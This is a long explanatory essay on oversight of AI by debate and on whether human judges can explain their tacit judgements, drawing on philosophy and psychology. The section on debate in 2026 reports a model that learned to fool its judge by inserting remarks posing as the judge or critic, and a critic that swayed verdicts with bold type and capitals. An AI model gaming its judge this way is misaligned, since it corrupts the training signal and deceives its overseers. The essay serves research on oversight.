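# Overseeing AI by argument when people cannot explain their own judgements

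## Oversight by argument and the judge it relies on

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot settle by themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and developers use the verdict to train the systems. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that tries to keep human supervision useful as AI systems come to know and do more than their supervisors.

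Debate depends on the hope that two able opponents will break a hard question into small claims that the judge can check directly. But people also judge by style, word choice and what they expected to find, and often they cannot say which of these influenced them. A tacit cue is a feature that changes a person's verdict even though the person cannot name it or say how much it counted. How well debate works with judges who rely on tacit cues depends on what it requires of a judge.

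### Why developers train AI systems on human verdicts

To train an AI system, developers score its outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In a game of Go, a program can compute the score by counting the points, but most useful tasks have no such program, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. For those tasks, people supply the training signal, either by demonstrating the task or by judging attempts at it. People can judge more tasks than they can demonstrate. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, though hardly anyone could work its joints to make it do one.

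Verdicts are also useful for teaching a system what people value, because judges don't have to explain them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, assumed that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, and that people may be unable to report the reasoning behind their intuitions about them. People can still say which of two particular outcomes is better, and with enough such answers, a machine learning system can learn the pattern and apply it to new cases. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a reward model to predict their verdicts and use it for most of the scoring.

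Oversight becomes difficult when the judges cannot tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot take in enough of either to judge what an AI system is doing. Developers could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but a system would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback. In practice, they use a substitute they can measure sooner, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for that may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

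Irving and Askell noted that a person's direct answer may be wrong even on smaller questions, because the person may be biased, lack the medical or legal knowledge the question requires, or not have time to think it through. Such errors do more harm in training than in an opinion poll. A system that learns only from human approval has no other way to tell what is true, so an answer with a well-hidden flaw earns the same reward as a correct one, and the system learns to produce more of both.

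### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed helping the judge with a second AI system that has a strong incentive to find flaws in the first system's answer. Since a person may also misjudge an alleged flaw, the first system can respond, then the second replies, and so on.

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from going easy on the other. Developers repeat this over many questions, typically with one model playing both sides, and use each verdict as the reward. After training, they can ask the model for its answer without holding a debate.

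Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a person who wants to know where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge may have changed sides twice, first because they had forgotten about passports and then because they had not known about the expedited service. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat her first answer.

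The exchange leaves out many considerations, such as the quality of the beaches and the price of the flight. The judge sees only one path through a large tree of possible arguments. That path is still informative if both debaters are good, since Alice would have raised the price of the flight if she had expected to win on it. This reasoning depends on what Irving, Christiano and Amodei called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented it as an empirical claim that might hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

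Their example of counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a number so large that the judge could not count them. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. For a range of about a million numbers, about twenty such steps leave a single number. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

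The check on the single number is a leaf question, a small question that ends a chain of argument and that the judge answers directly. In a well-run debate, the judge's answer to the leaf question decides the outcome, and the steps above it only connect that answer to the original question.

### The 2018 result and what it assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues backed the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. H takes a question q and whatever the debaters have said, and returns yes or no.

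If H answers alone, it can settle only questions in the class P, which are those a polynomial-time procedure can settle. If one AI system supplies a piece of evidence x and H checks it, the answer is yes when some x exists with H(q, x) = yes. This covers the larger class NP, which contains puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes. This means Alice can make a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every", which lets debate settle harder questions. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This class includes perfect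 play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

By the theorem, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei called this an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They inferred from it that a weak judge need not limit the strength of the systems being supervised.

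Later work suggested that the judge could do even less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits.

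"One can choose" means only that some suitable judge exists for each problem, and it remains to be shown that a given person is that judge. The proof also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters lack it, so they can produce obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. The proof further assumes that the judge, H, returns the right answer at every leaf. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) objected in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that such analyses treat the judge as known and leave out learning, although debate is a training method. In their model, the debaters must learn from verdicts alone how the judge decides. The paper then allows k of the verdicts to be wrong. In standard models of learning, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. For debate, the paper constructs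 cases in which the mistakes grow in proportion to d times k, where d can be any constant above one. These are worst cases, and human error may do less harm, but they show that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes.

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement as a black-box oracle, which answers a question with yes or no and gives no reasons. The theorem therefore requires the judge to decide correctly, but not to be able to say how.

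Li and colleagues' new protocol makes some allowance for unreliable judgements. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers, exactly 50, support her. Bob can win by showing that a single bad paper would overturn her conclusion. If she claims two thirds of the papers, he has to pick one and dispute it. Alice therefore needs arguments that still hold when one piece of evidence fails. A person still has to judge the last disputed piece correctly.

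Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that improves the judgement of people who adjust when a debater exposes their bias, and worsens the judgement of people who welcome whatever confirms it, since debaters learn to supply it. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but said that this was only an intuition.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, a related method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year as debate, splits questions into parts without using an opponent. A person takes a hard question, thinks of subquestions that would help, gives each one to a copy of the current AI system and combines the replies. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer in a single step. The improved system becomes the helper, the person can now manage somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats.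 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the system learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments do not show whether people can split the questions they care about. Debate is easier for people in this respect, because a trained opponent looks for the weak point and no human has to think of the right subquestion. Both methods still end in small questions that someone has to answer directly.

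### Two ways of knowing

It may be impossible to break some knowledge into small questions. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on a series of debates between people, many about physics problems, with human judges. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things: step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many examples. They wrote that debate focuses on verifying things by step-by-step reasoning.

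They drew the line there for a practical reason. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but much less often able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert thinks in concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience with them. In a debate, the expert would have to defend that trust or make a longer argument that doesn't use those concepts.

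This is a working hypothesis that Barnes and Christiano did not set out to test. The two ways also mix. They noted that an honest debater may reach a conclusion by intuitive shortcuts and only afterwards construct the argument that the judge sees. They were concerned with what the AI system knows, but the same division applies to the judge, who may check a leaf question by working through it, as with the prime number, or may just recognise the answer.

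### A letter that sounds wrong

Suppose a judge must decide whether the person who signed a typed letter also wrote it. The judge has corresponded with the supposed author for years. Alice argues that the letter is genuine, and Bob argues that someone else wrote it. They agree that the postmark proves nothing and that a relative could have known the family news in the letter. They still disagree about whether the supposed author would have put things this way. The judge rereads the letter and feels that it "sounds wrong", but cannot say which sentence sounds wrong. Bob therefore has no particular sentence to build on, and Alice has none to attack.

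There is a fact about who wrote the letter, so the verdict is right or wrong whether or not the judge can defend it. The question is also about as small as a question can get, but the answer can't be checked in the way the last step of the prime count can. Someone who doubts that a number is prime can redo the division. The only way to check the judge's ear is to read the letter and see whether it sounds wrong to you too.

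The judge may have learned a real regularity from years of correspondence, perhaps in how the author opens a paragraph. Or the judge may have heard a rumour of forgery that morning and would have found any letter odd. Bob wins in both cases, and training rewards him equally. Irving and colleagues anticipated difficulties of this kind. They observed that people routinely reason about complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise, and that such matters are hard to debate.

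### Debate in 2026

For several years researchers mostly studied debate as an aid to judges and seldom trained models with it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early gain in accuracy from such training, where previous attempts had found no significant one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model solved competition mathematics problems, a critic running on the same model attacked each solution, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and late in training nearly every solution contained remarks posing as the judge's or the critic's. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed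 there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. The judge was still easily swayed by style. A critic free to write at length won almost every debate, so the team had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. Even then, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the critic used bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws.

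Other results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser brought no gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit for model judges in three of five pairings. The research group Arcadia Alignment, using a stand-in for training that takes less compute, found that adding a critic generally helped but optimising the critic added almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models to do most of the judging in future, while people write the rules and audit the results. They have not yet tried debate training on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success.

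## What makes a judgement tacit

A judgement is tacit when at least one tacit cue affected the verdict. A tacit cue is a feature of the case or of the judge's circumstances that the judge, though willing to answer, cannot name or cannot give the weight of. It affected the verdict if changing it alone would have led to a different verdict or made the same one less likely. The judge of the letter gave a verdict without a reason, but that alone does not make the judgement tacit, since people often keep their reasons to themselves.

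A long enough investigation might uncover almost any cue behind a judgement, so "cannot explain" has to mean "cannot explain within some limit". For debate, the natural limit is what the judge has during the debate, namely the letter, the debaters' questions and as much time as the exchange allows.

Suppose the judge writes down everything that seemed to matter. Someone who has never corresponded with the author then uses these notes to sort a new pile of letters into genuine and forged. If this person sorts them as the judge would, the notes probably contain the judge's cues. If not, the judge was probably relying on something missing from the notes.

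### What a tacit judgement is not

The judge may notice that the letter misspells the name of the author's daughter and keep quiet about it to spare the family. This reason is unsaid but not tacit, because the judge would give it if Bob asked.

Other reasons take some effort to find. An hour later, the judge may reread the letter and see that it is full of exclamation marks, which the author never used. The judge hadn't looked closely enough the first time. But if only a statistician with the author's complete correspondence could find the cue, it is tacit for the judge, even though someone else can discover it. A reason found afterwards also may not be what produced the verdict, and psychologists have run many experiments on whether people can tell if it was.

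People also confuse tacit judgements with fuzzy tasks. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, as with identifying objects in images or deciding what a research paper implies. Fuzziness is a property of the task, whereas tacitness is a property of one person's judgement. A mathematician who senses that a proof is wrong before finding the faulty line is making a tacit judgement on a crisp task. Two reviewers may disagree about what a paper implies and each give full reasons, so a fuzzy task may involve little tacit judgement.

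Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, people can tell whether an image contains a bus, even if they would struggle to say exactly why the answer is right. A task is hard to supervise when human verdicts on it are systematically wrong. The paper is mainly about tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, which Bowkis and colleagues find throughout alignment research.

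A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, and some biases are easy to state. For example, a judge may admit to giving old friends the benefit of the doubt and keep doing it. A tacit cue might not be a bias. If the judge has picked up how the author really writes, the cue makes the verdict more accurate.

### Polanyi: knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, and can ride well even with a wrong theory of balance.

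Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When we recognise a face, we attend to the face as a whole, which he called focal awareness. We rely on the eyes, the mouth and much else, but our awareness of these details is subsidiary. We have trouble reporting them because we use them to attend to something else. If we turn our attention to the details, we stop perceiving the whole. For example, if we repeat a word twenty times while attending to the movements of our lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything to us.

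Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but cannot state the principles that keep them upright. As an unconscious example, Polanyi cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel.

His best experimental evidence came from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they misidentified the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for several years before accepting it in 1960. In experiments of this kind, people could easily observe the cues once someone had pointed them out, so a cue that is tacit at first can later become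 easy to name. People who avoided shocks knowingly also behaved differently from those who did so without knowing how.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi argued that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because a person needs tacit knowledge to understand and apply any explicit rule. His example was the rule for balancing a bicycle. To correct a tilt of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this formula, so a person can know the explanation of a skill and still lack the skill.

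If Polanyi is right, even checking whether a number is prime is partly tacit. That may be true, but "tacit" then no longer distinguishes checking a prime from judging a letter. The narrower definition does distinguish them, since a judge who divides by three can say that the verdict rested on the remainder. Polanyi may also have been describing more than one phenomenon. Preston (2022) argued that Polanyi's theory works better for some of his problems than for others, and that Polanyi was wrong to think they all follow a common pattern. Judging a letter is more like recognising a face than riding a bicycle, because it ends in a claim that is either true or false.

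### Ryle: knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that intelligent action does not always come from consulting facts or rules. He distinguished knowing facts from being able to do something well. A weak chess player might learn every maxim from a strong one, recite them all, and still play badly. Seeing a joke also takes intelligence, but people do not argue themselves into finding it funny.

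Ryle's main argument was a regress. If every intelligent act required the person to think of a rule first, and thinking of the rule were itself an intelligent act, then that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. A puzzle he borrowed from Lewis Carroll makes a similar point about reasoning. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, and still doesn't see it. Adding that the conclusion follows from the premises together with the first addition doesn't help either. At some point the pupil has to make the inference themselves, whatever further statements they accept. Similarly, however finely debaters split a question, the judge has to see for themselves that the last step holds.

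Ryle objected to explaining skill by saying that a skilled person knows the rules "implicitly". He called this a "shuffle", because someone could know all the rules implicitly and still fail to apply them. On his view, a judge who hears that a letter sounds wrong need not be consulting a hidden rule about the author's prose. He still held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, even if the skilled person cannot do so.

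Philosophers have reopened the question since 2001, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, namely knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. The obvious objection is that a swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truly tell you, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and you can believe it without being able to swim. Defenders reply that you must know the fact in a distinctively practical way, and critics find this notion obscure or circular. The dispute matters little for a judge in a debate, because a judge who knows a fact about the author's style only in a practical way still can't put it into a sentence for Alice and Bob to argue over.

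### Collins: knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what people call tacit knowledge may only be knowledge that nobody has written down yet. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying how scientists learn experiments from each other, eventually accepted much of this objection.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed attempts to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. A crystal with a higher Q rings for longer after being set vibrating. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million about twenty years earlier, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Researchers from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week, and a member of the Moscow team worked twice in Glasgow, where they obtained a high value during the second visit. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at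 Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, diagrams or formulas. This definition covers five very different cases. An experimenter may be hiding tricks of the trade. Two experimenters may pay attention to different variables, so that one doesn't think to mention what the other needs to know. Some things are easier to demonstrate than to describe. An experimenter may not realise that a habit of theirs matters, and a visitor may copy it unknowingly. Finally, people exercise some abilities, such as speaking their native language in acceptable phrases, without knowing how.

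The leader of the Glasgow group trusted the Moscow results before he had seen a high measurement. He told Collins that occasionally you meet somebody and "you just know". When Collins pressed him, he added that the visitor would predict that a certain change would make the reading worse, and it did. Successful predictions are a good reason to trust an experimenter, and anyone can assess them, so at least part of what he "just knew" was a reason he had not yet given.

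In a later reply to reviewers, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, wrote that all his earlier work had run three kinds of tacit knowledge together:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to know. People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body, as with balancing on a bicycle. Collins thought that people could in principle make this explicit too, as Polanyi's formula does.
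- **Collective** tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins did not foresee anyone making this kind explicit, though he left open that someone might.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and, as Collins noted, feel the same to the person who has them. A judge therefore can't tell by introspection whether a reason is missing because nobody has asked for it or because nobody could state it. The boundary of the collective kind is also disputed. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objected that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from interacting with each other, which doesn't require knowledge that belongs to a group.

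The objection about unwritten knowledge rules out many supposed cases of tacit judgement. In a debate, asking the judge what seemed odd should be enough to bring out relational knowledge. The remaining cases involve cues that the judge still can't name after being asked, though someone else may well be able to discover them.

### Learning a grammar one cannot state

Arthur Reber, an American psychologist, tried to create such cues in the laboratory. In experiments he published in 1967, participants memorised strings of letters without knowing that the strings followed an artificial grammar. The grammar was like a railway map with a letter on each stretch of track, where any route from the entrance to the exit spelled a permitted string. One route might give a T, then any number of S's, then an X. Reber then told the participants that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked which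 of a set of new strings followed them. They were right about 79% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, but they couldn't state the grammar. Reber concluded that they had absorbed its abstract structure without being aware of it, and called this implicit learning.

Critics replied that the participants might have learned something much simpler that they could state. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marked parts, treated as rules, accounted for the participants' accuracy. Reber and his colleagues answered that people will mark something if told to, even when they are guessing. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only permitted pairs of letters judged new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

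In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the test with the judge's notes. Their learners paused from time to time to tell an unseen partner how to choose the right strings. Partners who had only these instructions did better than chance, but worse than the learners.

The participants' failure to state Reber's grammar proves little by itself, because they may never have used that grammar. A fair test asks them for the cues they did use. On that test, they could report a good deal, but their reports were still incomplete. Similarly, in the case of the letter, the judge may still have a reason to give even if they can't describe the author's style as a linguist would.

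Zoltán Dienes and Ryan Scott later separated knowing that a string is wrong from knowing what makes it wrong. A person can be confident and correct that a string is wrong, yet have no idea why. The judge of the letter claims to be in this state.

### Style, word choice and priors

Style, word choice and priors can all act as tacit cues, but they differ in how easily someone else can detect them.

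Style is how a debater presents a claim, including its length, layout and tone. Researchers can test its effect by giving one group of judges an argument in plain text and another group the same argument with bold type and capitals, then comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, style affected them, even if every judge denies it.

Word choice is harder to isolate, because changing a word often changes the claim. "The minister refused to answer" means more than "the minister did not answer", and a judge may be right to treat them differently. In the letter, the words are the main evidence of who wrote it. So whether a judge should ignore word choice depends on the question.

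A prior is something the judge brings to the case, and the judge can state it as a number. Suppose the judge thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the letter is a forgery, which is odds of 1 to 9. The judge then reads it, and it sounds wrong. Suppose a letter is six times more likely to sound wrong to this judge if it is a forgery than if it is genuine. Six is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for combining the two is:

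odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of forgery, so Alice wins. If a rumour had raised the prior to 50%, the odds would be 6 to 1, or about 86%, and Bob would win even though the letter and the ear were unchanged.

The judge may state a prior of "10%" without knowing which memories and impressions produced it. The calculation also assumes that the prior doesn't affect how the letter sounds to the judge. If the rumour makes the letter sound odder, the rumour counts twice, once in the prior and once in the reading, and the judge will be more confident than the evidence warrants. Neither the judge nor the debaters can detect this double counting from the figure alone.

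### Four cases

Recognising a familiar face is tacit by this definition. Different eyes or a different chin would change the judgement. People can name these features but can't say how much each one counted, and almost any description they give also fits many other people. Polanyi noted that the British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics that witnesses could use to assemble a likeness, and that the result was still only one clue among others.

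A native speaker who hears "she explained me the problem" knows that something is wrong. Most speakers can point to the fault and correct it to "explained the problem to me", but can't say why "told me the problem" is fine when "explained me the problem" isn't. A linguist may be able to explain the difference, so the same judgement can be tacit for one person and explicit for another. Pointing to the fault is useful in a debate even without an explanation, because it gives the opponent something specific to answer.

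The judgement that a picture shows a bus is at least partly tacit. A person can explain it by mentioning the wheels and the rows of windows, but many trams and coaches fit that description too, and the person hasn't said what combination of features settled the matter. The incomplete explanation does little harm, since other people can look at the picture and will nearly always agree.

The letter is the hardest of the four cases for a debate, because the judge cannot even point to a sentence. The verdict fits the definition whether it came from a real pattern in the author's prose or from the rumour. The rumour is a tacit cue even if the judge remembers hearing it, as long as the judge cannot say how it affected the verdict.

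### Explanation and reliability

Whether people can explain a verdict is thus separate from whether such verdicts tend to be right. Nineteenth-century physicists could say why they believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Water waves travel through water and sound travels through air, so it seemed that light must travel through something too. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of a whole field getting a judgement wrong. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

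Unexplained judgements can go wrong just as consistently. In an experiment that Polanyi described, Smith and Henrickson flashed a picture of a smiling face too briefly for anyone to identify it, then showed unsmiling faces for long enough to be seen clearly. People saw the unsmiling faces as smiling slightly. They could not have given the real reason, and asking more people would not have corrected the error, because the same cue would have biased them all in the same way.

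The right-hand column of the table lists the tasks that are hard to supervise. Psychologists have studied when an unexplained verdict belongs in the left-hand column.

| | Verdicts usually right | Verdicts systematically wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can explain the verdict** | Checking a step in a proof by working through it | Accepting the aether because waves seemed to need a medium |
| **The person cannot explain the verdict** | Seeing that a picture contains a bus | Seeing a slight smile on an unsmiling face after an unidentifiable glimpse of a smiling one |

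## Whether people know why they judged as they did

Unlike the judge who can say only that the letter "sounds wrong", most people have a reason ready when asked why they liked a film or turned down a job applicant. In a debate, Alice and Bob would argue about the reason the judge gave, which is worth their time only if the judge actually decided for that reason.

Introspective access is a person's ability to observe, rather than guess, what caused their own judgement. People who lack it may sincerely give a reason that did not cause the judgement, which psychologists call confabulation.

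### Reporting a plausible cause

Polanyi had written that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people also tell more than they can know. On their account, people who explain a judgement usually consider what would plausibly cause a judgement of that sort and report that as the cause, rather than looking back at how the judgement came about. Suppose a guest says that she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. She may only have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties and then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there, even though this feels to her like introspection.

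People take most of these theories of cause and effect from their culture, and many of the theories are true. A driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is right, but a passenger could correctly give the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson therefore held that an accurate report does not prove introspective access. To demonstrate such access, people must explain their own judgements better than an observer who has only a description of the situation.

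Nisbett and Wilson's thesis is about causes. They accepted that people know many private facts better than anyone else does, such as what they are paying attention to, feeling and intending. They thought this knowledge helps create the impression that people also see the causes.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence came from a shop, where the researchers, posing as consumer surveyors, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell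 of the garments.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some learned "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

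People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

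Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. The experiments do show that people can be wrong about simple influences they are fully able to see and describe.

### Comparing people with observers

Nisbett and Bellows compared participants with observers more directly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen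 the file answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The table gives the results as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they do not move together, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
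|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence but had almost no idea what had affected their other three ratings. Observers were about as accurate as readers on each of the four. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation was that people share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. Earlier experiments had found that people rate someone more kindly when they expect to meet her, but people do not commonly believe this about themselves.

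Using averages weakens the comparison. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant less and the other half like the applicant more, and each reader knew which way it had affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero. An observer who guessed "no effect" would match both, even though every reader knew something that the observer did not. Since each reader saw only one version of the file, the researchers could not measure how the coffee affected any one person. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the study used the wrong statistical tests, and their own analysis of it found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their mental processes. They also complained that the thesis never defined the processes that people supposedly could not access. They thought researchers should study when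 people have access rather than whether they have it.

### Did the position of the stockings cause the choice?

Smith and Miller also questioned the stocking study, and Newell and Shanks (2014) developed their objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers mostly examined the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. If they preferred each new pair that was at least as good as the last, they would end up choosing the far-right pair, because all four were identical. They would then have been comparing quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compared this to someone who looks at a different apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show that the shoppers were unaware of what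 they were doing, the original researchers needed to ask them whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, but never did.

This is a good objection to the claim that the shoppers knew nothing about how they had decided. But position was still a tacit cue, because moving a pair from one end to the other changed its chance of being chosen, and no shopper could say so. If judges in a debate decided by a similar rule, the debater who spoke last would have an advantage, even if every judge could state the rule perfectly.

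In a commentary printed with Newell and Shanks's review, a philosopher raised a different problem. People have no good reason to prefer one identical stocking over another, so any reason they give must be wrong. The philosopher compared concluding from this that introspection is unreliable to testing colour vision in the dark. People may report their reasons well when they have some. The philosopher conceded that this is hard to test, because the experimenter would need to know the real reason independently. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) continues the argument over the stockings, contending that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to observe.

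Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected to the timing and form of the questions. They argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while working on a task. A researcher who asks "why" afterwards may be asking about something the person never attended to, and then the person can only infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson had asked their questions seconds or minutes after the judgement. They acknowledged that they had not tried interrupting people during a judgement or coaching them in introspection.

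Newell and Shanks combined such points into requirements for a fair test. Researchers should ask about information that bears on the decision, ask during the decision or straight after it, give people the same prompts they had when deciding, and make sure that embarrassment does not distort the answers. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the decision-making research they reviewed. They also cited three studies from the 1980s in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did, contrary to the 1977 paper's claim.

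### Choice blindness

Another limitation of the stocking study is that it shows a pattern across a group but can't show that any particular shopper was mistaken, since some shoppers would have preferred the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that the 1977 paper had been widely cited but had not led to an experimental programme. They had recently found a way to show that an individual had given a false reason.

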